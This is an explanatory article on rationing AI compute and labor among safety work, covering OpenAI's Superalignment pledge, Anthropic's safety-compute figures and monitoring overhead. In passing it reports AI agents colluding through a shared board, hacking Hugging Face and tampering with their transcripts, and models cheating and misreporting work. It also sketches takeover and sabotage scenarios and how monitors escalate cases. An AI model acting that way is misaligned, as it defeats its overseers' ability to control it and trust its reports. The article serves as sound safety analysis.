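# Dividing scarce early AI labor and compute among safety uses

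## What is scarce early AI labor, and why would it have to be rationed?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to their AI models and also use copies of them in-house to write code and run experiments. AI labor is the work these copies do. It depends on compute, the computing power of the chips in data centers, which can be measured in chip-hours or as a share of all the compute a company owns and rents. Many people who study AI risk expect a period, perhaps a short one, in which AI first becomes good enough to do much of the work of making later, stronger AI safe. Customers and the researchers building the next model will want the same chips during that period, so someone will have to decide how many go to safety and what the copies running on them should do.

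### From chips to work

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of copies a company can keep busy is the number of tokens its chips can process in a day divided by the number that a day's work requires. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, applies this method. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used about 480,000 of them to run models. Those chips could perform around 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, needed perhaps 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which allows 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages came to about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

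Converting tokens into an equivalent number of human workers is difficult. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, a working day is about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a human an hour, and at that rate OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

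Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, made the same division for research work. They put OpenAI's output at about 10^13 tokens a day and a researcher's day at 500,000 tokens, which gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error. Their figure assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. It may be too high for the early period, since the first systems to reach a new level could well use far more tokens on each task. If a researcher's day took ten times as many tokens, the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to 2 million.

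In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) give the number of copies as A × K ÷ c, where K is the compute set aside for running models, A is the efficiency of the software and c is the compute that one copy needs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shortens this to compute times efficiency, so a company can get more AI labor by adding chips or by getting more out of the chips it has. By June 2026, the top one percent of daily users inside OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over several agents at once, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

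Automated researchers need compute for their experiments as well as for running the copies themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two uses from a third, training new models. A copy that has an idea for making models more honest, for example, needs chips to test it on a model. Whitfill and Wu therefore treat research compute as a separate input. If it strongly complements labor, doubling the number of copies without giving them more compute for experiments adds little. An allocation to safety has to include enough compute both to run the researchers and to test their ideas.

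### One chip-hour, one use

A laboratory divides its chips among customer inference, capability research and safety work. Customer inference means running models for paying and other outside users, and capability research means training stronger models and finding better ways to train them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of this choice, starts from the constraint that the three shares add up to one. For example, a chip can't test a model for deception during an hour it spends answering customers' questions.

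Anthropic describes much the same situation in its IPO filing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, serving customers accounted for no more than 27 percent of the compute bill, while training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion total. Adding capacity takes time, because Anthropic's capacity came from purchases made 12 to 18 months earlier. Short-term compute is an alternative, but it usually costs more per unit. By the spring, paying customers had already run into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

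The constraint is slightly oversimplified. Gan also quotes Anthropic's warning that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, and some chips bought for training might serve customers badly. One use of compute can also benefit another, even though each chip-hour can go to only one use. Gan's baseline assumes that half of the ordinary rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since a laboratory learns something from watching its deployed models. Safety work can also lead to stronger models, which is called capability spillover. Spillover makes it hard to classify a project as safety or capabilities work, but the project still uses chip-hours.

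Outsiders face the same shortage when they try to buy AI labor. Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that AI companies might withhold their best models from a foundation that wanted AI labor at the critical moment. They might also charge more than the foundation could afford, because a company would set the price at what the chips were worth to it for training its next model. She expects the market to be fairly open at first but is much less sure about later.

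### Why the period may be short

Cotra uses "crunch time" to mean the short period in which AI speeds up its own development before it becomes too powerful to manage. She assumes by default that this period lasts about 12 months, but also mentions six or 18. She proposes moving as much AI labor as possible during those months from building better AI to protecting people against it. This can work only if AI becomes useful for safety at least six months or so before it becomes uncontrollable. If a system went from modest to overwhelming capability within weeks, nobody would have time to redirect its labor. The plan would also fail if AI were very good at improving AI but poor at everything else, because crunch time would begin without AI that could do the protective work.

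*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, gives two more exact markers. Automated Coder is AI that fully automates software engineering, and top-expert-dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's worked example, getting from the first to the second takes 1.5 years at full speed and ends in an AI takeover 75% of the time. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed. Gan's model also runs for 18 months, but he took that figure from this example, so it isn't independent evidence.

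Chan and colleagues estimate a period of similar length using a different method. If AI did all AI research, each improvement would enlarge the research workforce that makes the next one, and under their central estimates the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. This depends on r, which measures whether the workforce grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress speeds up if r is above one and slows if it is below one. Historical data give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, but the plausible range extends below one in two of the three research fields studied. Training runs, which can take three months or more, and a shortage of chips for experiments could also lengthen the period.

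AI labor may become much more plentiful within a year, but safety work that has to be finished before a dangerous model exists cannot wait for that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that running a model of fixed ability becomes about ten times more efficient each year while the compute for running models grows 2.5 times, so a company that can run a thousand copies now could run 25,000 a year later. But capability research draws on the same growth, and by then there would be stronger models to worry about than the ones the thousand copies were studying.

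### Trust as a second limit

Chips determine how many copies of an AI can run, but how much of the output people can use also depends on whether they can trust it. Trusted AI here means a system whose work people can rely on for a given task, either because they have good evidence about its behavior or because they can check what it produces. The same system might deserve trust for one task and not another. A programmer can run a patch to see whether it closes a security hole, but there is no similar test for an argument that the next model will stay honest.

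Present systems suggest that AI labor can be plentiful without being trustworthy. Chan and colleagues note that these systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and that using AI to oversee AI reliably remains an unsolved problem. In 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests separately set up a shared message board, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

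Cotra argues that if people check everything, checking becomes the bottleneck, but if they stop, they may give the AI the power to take over. She also argues that the problem extends beyond alignment research, since an AI that wanted to be able to threaten people with a bioweapon would have reason to do poor work on biodefense.

A laboratory can run out of people to check AI work before it runs out of chips. Suppose it can run 1,000 copies of a model on safety work, and each of its 20 staff members can properly check what ten copies produce in a day. The laboratory can then rely on the work of 200 copies. Running another 1,000 copies would not increase that number, but a better automatic test, or a second model that reliably caught the first one's errors, might increase it a great deal. Checking models also need chips, so part of any safety budget goes to checking the work that the rest produces.

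### How much for safety, and for which safety work

Four kinds of work lay claim to the compute that a laboratory sets aside for safety, and together they make up the safety uses:

- Alignment research looks for ways to make models honest and obedient to their developers' intentions. Copies might test whether a new training method makes a model admit its mistakes or merely hide them better.
- Defense protects society against what AI makes possible. Copies might search the software of a power grid for security holes and repair them before an attacker finds them.
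- Evaluation, which includes monitoring, finds out what models can do and what they are doing. Copies might read the logs of other copies and raise an alarm when one tries to leave its test environment.
- Coordination helps people and governments to agree. Copies might search for terms on AI development that two rival states could both accept.

Cotra calls alignment the foundation of everything else, though the other three do not simply wait their turn.

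Any such allocation requires two decisions. The first sets the safety share, the fraction of a stated total of compute that goes to safety work. The second divides that share among the four uses. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute and adopts the starting split in Gan's model, which is 50 percent for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. Gan assumed this split rather than measuring it, and the division of the safety share below is arbitrary.

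| Use | Units | Share of all compute | Share of safety compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 500 | 50% | |
| Customer inference | 450 | 45% | |
| Safety work, of which: | 50 | 5% | 100% |
| Alignment research | 20 | 2% | 40% |
| Evaluation | 15 | 1.5% | 30% |
| Defense | 10 | 1% | 20% |
| Coordination | 5 | 0.5% | 10% |

Doubling the safety share to 100 units means cutting either the customers' share to 400 or capability research's share to 450. The managers of those departments, investors and rival companies all have a stake in that decision. Moving five units from alignment research to evaluation takes no compute from customers, so safety staff could debate it without affecting sales. That choice depends on the marginal return of each use, which is the reduction in risk that one more unit of compute would produce there.

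The decisions still affect each other. If the company lacks people to check its alignment research, five more units for monitoring may do more good than fifty more for research copies whose work nobody can check. Dividing the safety share well also achieves little if the share is tiny. Cotra thinks the laboratories' plans are most likely to fail because the laboratories never make the big shift toward safety, so that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able people might put only 100 on safety. In the invented company, that would be one unit in a thousand, split four ways.

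A percentage of compute is only clear if the total is stated. The 50 units are 5 percent of all the company's compute but 9 percent of the compute that does not serve customers, and a press release could truthfully use either figure. The choice of total matters more as compute grows. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so the company would own 8,000 units after 18 months. A promise of 5 percent of whatever the company owns would then provide 400 units, while a promise of 5 percent of what it owned on the day of the announcement would still provide 50, or about 0.6 percent of the new total.

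## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute?

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In the opening paragraph of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down the page, it described the commitment as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" on aligning superintelligence but said it expected many other teams to contribute.

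### What the compute was for

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and run it on vast amounts of compute. First they would need a way to train it on tasks too hard for people to grade, for instance by having other AI systems help grade them. They would then search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. They also meant to train some misaligned models on purpose, to see whether their techniques caught them. They gave themselves until mid-2027.

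In Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, Leike described the strategy as turning compute into alignment. The team had about 20 people, and he thought it was unlikely to exceed 100 before the four years ended. Growth would come instead from copies of the automated researcher, equivalent to millions of employees.

Leike also explained that OpenAI chose 20 percent because it was large enough to show that the company was serious, but not so large that people would doubt it could keep the promise and still train leading models. He believed it was the largest single investment in alignment anyone had made, and plausibly larger than all the others combined. OpenAI had not based the figure on an estimate of what the research required. Leike said he didn't know how much compute the team would need. It might be much less than 20 percent, or enough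 that the team would have to ask for more.

In August 2023 Leike told Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that none of the methods then available was ready to run at scale. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had turned out to be of little use for alignment research. Leike expected to know within two years which techniques would work and to have the automated researcher mostly finished within three, so the heaviest use of compute would come late. A modest budget in the first year would have fit this plan, as long as the team got the compute it asked for.

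### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Sutskever left in the middle of that month, and Leike announced his resignation within days. The company then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other jobs.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024), a Fortune article based on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team's compute budget never came close to 20 percent. OpenAI set these budgets every quarter. Researchers with new projects could apply between budget meetings for extra chips, called "flex" compute inside the company, but leadership routinely turned down the team's applications. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published some research,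 including December 2023 experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

All of Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or for the company shares they had earned. They could mostly speak to the team's side of the story, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment. But their accounts agree on the main point, and Leike made a similar complaint publicly. After resigning, he wrote on X that his team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

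The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five of them told Kahn that it became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, a member of OpenAI's board, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work. According to the sources, the team had lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Another source said that the shortage dated from the team's first days. On either account, the team's compute depended on how well it bargained each quarter, even though the company had already promised it 20 percent.

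Kahn gave no figure for what the team did receive, but a New Yorker article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave one in April 2026. The two reporters discuss the article in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team got only around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Old chips do less work in an hour, so if the team had 2 percent of the company's chips and each did a third of the work of a newer one, its share of the computing power would have been about 0.7 percent. The New Yorker figure is consistent with what Kahn's sources said, though both may rely on some of the same people.

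### What 20 percent of a past total comes to

OpenAI did not properly explain what total its promised 20 percent was a share of, or what period it covered, so it is unclear whether a budget of 1 or 2 percent broke the promise.

Leike told both Filan and Wiblin that "secured" covered all the compute OpenAI could use at the time plus everything it had placed purchase orders for. When Filan asked whether the company would keep the same proportion as it acquired more, Leike answered that this depended on how things went. Later in 2023, in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI described the commitment as 20 percent of the compute it "had secured by June 2023". The promise was thus for a fixed amount, but many people understood it to be larger. A South China Morning Post headline said the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and Wiblin introduced Leike's interview by saying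 that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources.

The schedule was even less clear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Part of the difficulty is that "compute" can mean chips or chip-hours. A promise of chips would mean setting aside a fifth of those OpenAI had secured and keeping them on alignment for four years, while a promise of chip-hours would give the team a fixed quantity to use up, like a grant.

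The difference is large when total compute is growing. Let 100 units be the work that the compute secured by mid-2023 can do in a year, and assume, for illustration, that OpenAI's total compute doubles every year. The first year runs from July 2023 to July 2024, and each percentage is a share of OpenAI's total compute that year.

| What the team gets | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years together |
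|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute, in units | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (1.3%) |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (5.3%) |
| 20 percent of each year's total | 20 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 300 (20%) |

The team would get 15 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. OpenAI's wording doesn't support the bottom row, which is roughly what the headlines suggested, but it fits both middle rows. Under the smaller of those two, OpenAI could keep its promise in full with 1.3 percent of the compute it had over the four years.

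Saving most of the compute for the end would have helped little. In the same example, if the team got one unit in each of the first three years and the remaining 17 in the fourth, those 17 units would be about 2 percent of that year's total. Growth may also have been faster than in the example. With Gan's six-month doubling time, the fourth-year total would be 6,400 units, and an evenly spread pledge would provide less than a tenth of 1 percent of it. Leike expected to need the most compute in the last year or two, when the automated researcher would be ready, but by then a share of the 2023 total would have been tiny compared with the compute used for the company's other work.

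The size of the pledge also depends on how many chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If it had as many chips on order in June 2023 as it was already running, the secured total would be twice the number running, and the pledge would be twice as large as one based only on running chips. OpenAI didn't give either number in its announcement.

If the New Yorker's 1 to 2 percent is a share of all OpenAI's compute at the time, the team would have received between 0.8 and 1.7 of the table's units in the roughly ten months it existed. Even the smallest reading of the promise, spread evenly, would have given it about 4. So the team was behind on any even schedule, which supports the complaints of the people who worked there. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the company never committed to an even schedule and has until July 2027 to spend the rest.

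### One team or the whole company

The argument over who was meant to receive the compute began soon after OpenAI disbanded the team. OpenAI said that it had moved the researchers into its wider research organization. Holmes discussed the change in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, published in The Information, and wrote that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. At the AI Seoul Summit that month, OpenAI said that its safety work had "always happened across OpenAI" and that its investment would only grow.

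Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and describing an approach that relied more on testing models in development and less on working out theoretically how to make much later ones safe. A reasonable argument for this approach is that researchers who work alongside the people building the next model learn sooner whether their methods work, and Leike himself had told Filan that his team's techniques should help align GPT-5. But a company can move its researchers and still set aside the compute it promised, and Kahn's article doesn't report either man saying what happened to that compute.

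On July 22, 2024, five US senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman with questions about safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to give 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps the company had taken or would take, and if not, what the actual percentage was.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. He wrote that in July 2023 OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period. He said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team, and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. He did not say how much compute OpenAI had used for safety so far.

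Kwon's wording preserved the fixed total, but other accounts omitted it almost immediately. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) paraphrased the promise as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, without saying when the company had secured them. Altman also omitted the fixed total in a post the next day, which NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". Anyone who saw only the post would conclude that a fifth of all OpenAI's chips were used for safety.

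Kwon was right that OpenAI hadn't promised the compute to a single team. The 2023 announcement referred to many teams. Before the dispute, when Wiblin suggested that Leike's group must have more compute per person than almost anyone, Leike replied that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". He said another group that was good at scaling might take over a method and use much of the compute on it.

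The weaker part of Kwon's answer is the phrase "AI safety", which is broader than the superintelligence alignment work to which OpenAI promised the compute in 2023. OpenAI said in the same announcement that this work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe and prevent misuse. Leike told Filan that aligning the company's current models already involved probably more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred, across many teams.

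If, for example, OpenAI was already using 15 of its 100 units of compute on product safety in 2023, it would have to find 20 more for superintelligence alignment under the original wording. Under Kwon's wording it would need only 5 more, and if product safety work grew along with the products, OpenAI might soon not need to add any. The broader promise also covers work that OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell its models. Customers don't want a chatbot that writes malware or insults them, and the training method that made ChatGPT polite also helped make it popular.

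The two kinds of work overlap, however. Researchers may learn something about monitoring far more capable agents by monitoring today's, and evaluation is a safety use in its own right. OpenAI could have argued that it was revising the promise because the categories had merged since 2023. Kwon instead wrote that OpenAI had intended the broad meaning all along, which is hard to reconcile with the announcement.

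Kahn's sources can't settle this. They knew what their own team received, but few people at OpenAI could have added up what every other team spent on work that might count, and the company has not published the total. OpenAI may have spent far more on safety than the 1 to 2 percent suggests, but nearly all of that spending may have gone to current products.

### Checking and penalty

OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the promise named nobody to check it, set no reporting schedule, and didn't say how the company would classify a project that served both safety and capability research. Leike told Filan that the team was accountable for its research goal and would have to tell the public if it missed the four-year deadline. He also argued that anyone auditing a model's safety should be independent of the laboratory that built it, since people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive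 to believe. His argument about models applies equally well to a compute budget, but nobody arranged an audit of the promised compute.

The public's information came from staff, and employees who left had to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that he hadn't known of the provision, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares under it and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. Two months later Kwon told the senators that OpenAI would not enforce the agreements unless both sides had promised not to disparage each other. If staff had been a little more afraid to talk, or if Leike had left quietly, the refusals might never have become public.

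The senators had more standing to ask than any journalist, but they only requested the information by letter, so Kwon could reply without giving a number. The team inside the company had no better way to check. It had no schedule for the promised compute to compare with its quarterly budget, so it couldn't show that any particular refusal broke the promise. The managers who refused were weighing each request for chips against all the others.

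OpenAI faced no penalty either. The commitment was voluntary, as Leike told Wiblin in praise of the company, and nobody had a right to enforce it because OpenAI had made no contract and broken no law by failing to keep it. But its reputation suffered and it lost staff. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April 2024, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of highly capable future AI were left by August. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo said some of the staff who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so the number of departures overstates how much of the research stopped.

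OpenAI has never formally withdrawn the pledge. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, records in *Superalignment Research Commitment* that on May 12, 2026, two years after the team ended, OpenAI still described a Superalignment team on a page about safety standards and said it was "committing 20% of our compute to solving it". ConductAtlas notes that OpenAI did not explain there how it measured compute, what period the commitment covered or how anyone could verify it. The page may be out of date, and ConductAtlas is the only source for it here. The total from which the 20 percent was taken had also changed again, from the compute OpenAI had secured by June 2023 to "our compute".

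The company's priorities may have shifted since. In August 2026 Altman said that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to systems for monitoring its models, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi. He didn't connect this to the 2023 promise. To show that it had kept that promise, OpenAI would need to publish how much compute it had secured by June 2023, how much it has used since then on aligning superintelligence, and which projects it counted.

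## How much compute and staff do laboratories give to safety now?

OpenAI has not published how much compute safety work has received under its 2023 pledge. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 17, 2026) reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development in one week of July.

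### What Anthropic measured

The post appeared days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading laboratories to slow down together. Anthropic also reported how much of its research AI now does and how closely it oversees its AI agents. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic tracks compute because its allocation shows where a developer is putting its effort. The company also considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", which would matter if laboratories had to prove to each other that they had slowed down.

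*אנתרופיק מציגה*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reports that Anthropic measured how it used its chips between July 13 and 20. That week may not be typical, because a large training run can occupy much of a laboratory's research compute for months, and the safety share may be quite different the week after it ends. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if the industry agrees to slow down.

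To get the 6 percent, the company had to sort its research into safety and capability work. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic counted compute that advanced both equally as capability work, and called its figures conservative for that reason. This rule could lower the reported safety share substantially. Suppose that of every 100 units of research compute, 6 went to safety, 10 to evenly mixed projects and 84 to capability. The safety share would be 6 percent under Anthropic's rule, 11 percent if the mixed projects were split evenly, and 16 percent if they all counted as safety.

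However, the rule covers only ties. If Anthropic assigned every other project wholly to whichever side it helped more, a project that was 60 percent useful for safety and 40 percent useful for capability would count entirely as safety, which would raise the figure. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether this effect is larger than that of the tie rule. Readers who worry about laboratories passing off capability research as safety will still prefer a rule that errs toward undercounting safety research, as Westover and Sheffield (2026) do in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*.

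Anthropic also reported that safety work took about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-led research, meaning research in which its model Claude takes the lead and people have a smaller part. This figure doesn't show how much compute AI-led research used, but it can't have been more than half of all research compute, because 12 percent of it would then have exceeded the 6 percent that safety received overall. If AI-led research used 20 of every 100 units, for example, safety would have received 2.4 of those 20 and 3.6 of the other 80, or 4.5 percent of the compute for research in which people had the larger part.

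So the work that Anthropic gives Claude leans more toward safety than the rest does. This could be deliberate, or safety research may contain more jobs that an AI can do by itself, such as putting a model through thousands of test conversations. Either way, safety's share could rise as Claude leads more of the research, but only if the mix of AI-led work stays the same. An AI that became better at designing training methods might soon spend most of its time on them.

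All of these figures come from Anthropic, which plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor metrics like these. The safety share is too small for a company to have invented it to impress people. A critic could object that about 94 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to work it did not classify as safety. In an exchange with Amodei that thezvi describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, one of Nathan Calvin's complaints was that the company spends heavily on speeding up AI research internally.

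### From research compute to all compute

The 6 percent is a share of research compute, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. Anthropic's stock-market filing allows a rough estimate of what share of all its compute this is. Gan reads the company's accounts as showing that paying customers took at most 27 to 38 percent of compute spending. If everything else was research, research took at least 62 to 73 percent, and 6 percent of that is 3.7 to 4.4 percent of all compute, or about 4 percent.

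This calculation makes four assumptions, and at least two of them are doubtful:

- It treats all compute that didn't serve paying customers as research. Some of it must have gone to other things, such as free users and employees' everyday use of Claude. If those took a tenth of all compute, the estimate would fall by 0.6 percentage points.
- It treats spending as a measure of compute. If Anthropic pays more per unit of computing power for research chips than for the ones that serve customers, research's share of the actual computing would be smaller than its share of the bill.
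- It applies one week in July to accounts that cover a much longer period.
- It assumes that no safety compute sits on the customer side. But Amodei has cited Anthropic's aggressive filtering of biology questions as a costly step that the company took for safety, and filters of that kind run while the model is answering customers. Counting them would raise the estimate.

The same method gives a rough estimate of $350 million for Anthropic's safety spending in the first half of 2026, which is 6 percent of the $5.9 billion or more that the company spent on training, research and internal use. Gan notes that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months in the year to mid-2026. If safety's share stayed at 6 percent, spending on it would have doubled at the same rate, and so would spending on the capability research that safety work has to keep up with.

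Gan cites the 6 percent next to the starting split in his model, which gives safety 5 percent of all compute, but the 6 percent is a share of research only. In his model, capability research and safety together take 55 percent of compute, so 6 percent of research would be only 3.3 percent of all compute. His scenario of a laboratory running at full speed therefore starts with somewhat more safety work than Anthropic's sample week suggests.

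### OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring

OpenAI changed its allocation in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused some training of its most advanced models and moved resources toward safety. OpenAI also put the compute overhead of its safety monitoring at about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Readers who remember the 2023 pledge could easily mistake this figure for its fulfillment.

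The Spanish technology site Xataka explains in *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* that OpenAI's 20 percent figure means monitoring a model takes about 20 percent more compute than running it unmonitored. OpenAI did not claim to spend 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers on alignment. If a job needs 100 chip-hours, monitoring adds about 20, so about one-sixth of the combined 120 goes to monitoring.

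The system first uses detectors that need little compute to examine the model's internal activity token by token. When they find something suspicious, they pass the case to AI agents, which investigate and decide what to do. Harder cases go to more powerful agents. The compute required depends heavily on the type of work, presumably because the agents use far more of it than the detectors and some jobs raise many more alarms than others.

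The share of OpenAI's total compute that goes to monitoring depends on how much of its work it monitors. In August, OpenAI required monitoring of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, and during tests in which models used tools. It also required monitoring for every use of Astra, a newer model with strong hacking skills. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 18 the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings. Monitoring would have increased OpenAI's total compute by 2 percent if monitored work had been 10 percent of that total before the overhead, and by 12 percent if it had been 60 percent.

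Mandatory monitoring also gets its compute differently from a research team. The Superalignment researchers had to request compute each quarter, and managers could refuse. Under a rule that every large training job must be monitored, the compute comes out of the job itself, and no one has to request it. With a fixed number of chips, a monitored run gets about a sixth less done. OpenAI could still relax the rule, and monitoring covers only part of the Superalignment team's purpose. It may catch a model that cheats, but researchers still have to find out how to train models not to cheat.

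### Staff, and Anthropic's delayed model

In August, Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own, according to Constantin. On November 30, eleven days after the company's stock-market debut, Amodei announced that it would start pre-training its next frontier model in January instead of November. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The delay will last at least six weeks, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Amodei will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

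Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference. The company is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. These employees would otherwise have been building or running the next model, so moving them takes labor from capability research, unlike hiring new safety staff.

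Calculating what share of Anthropic's staff this represents would require knowing how many technical employees it has and how many already worked on safety. The projects also go beyond the four safety uses. Some of the work protects Anthropic's model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft. The company has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters, partly to protect its technology from hackers. This is safety work in an ordinary sense because a stolen model could do great harm, but any company whose main assets are computer files would want much of it done anyway.

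A few dozen people can make a real difference to the oversight of Anthropic's AI labor, provided that the company's automatic screen catches the actions that matter. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. Soni reports that the company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions that month, or over 21,000. If a person needed five minutes to review each blocked action, about 11 full-time employees could review them all. Reviewing a billion actions at the same speed would take around half a million employees.

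The size of the delay is also hard to judge. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data under contract and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. At that speed, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks at the 2025 pace. But Anthropic delayed only the pre-training of one model, and its researchers can keep improving existing models.

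Starting pre-training later does not by itself move any compute to safety. The chips that would have begun pre-training in November might run alignment experiments until January, but they might also serve customers or test ideas for the next model. Amodei also announced a trial rule that new frontier models must wait 14 days before helping with capability research. This rule limits one use of compute without assigning the chips to another.

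### Why the percentages can't be compared

The published figures count different kinds of work, over different periods, as shares of different totals.

| Figure | Share of what | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Compute for AI research and development | July 13–20, 2026 | Research classified as safety, without evenly mixed work |
| Anthropic, 12% | Compute for AI-led research and development | The same week | The same |
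| OpenAI, 20% | Compute for the work it monitors, added on top | Estimate from August 2026 | Monitoring only |
| OpenAI, 20% | Compute secured when OpenAI made the pledge in July 2023 | Four years from July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment, later described as all AI safety |

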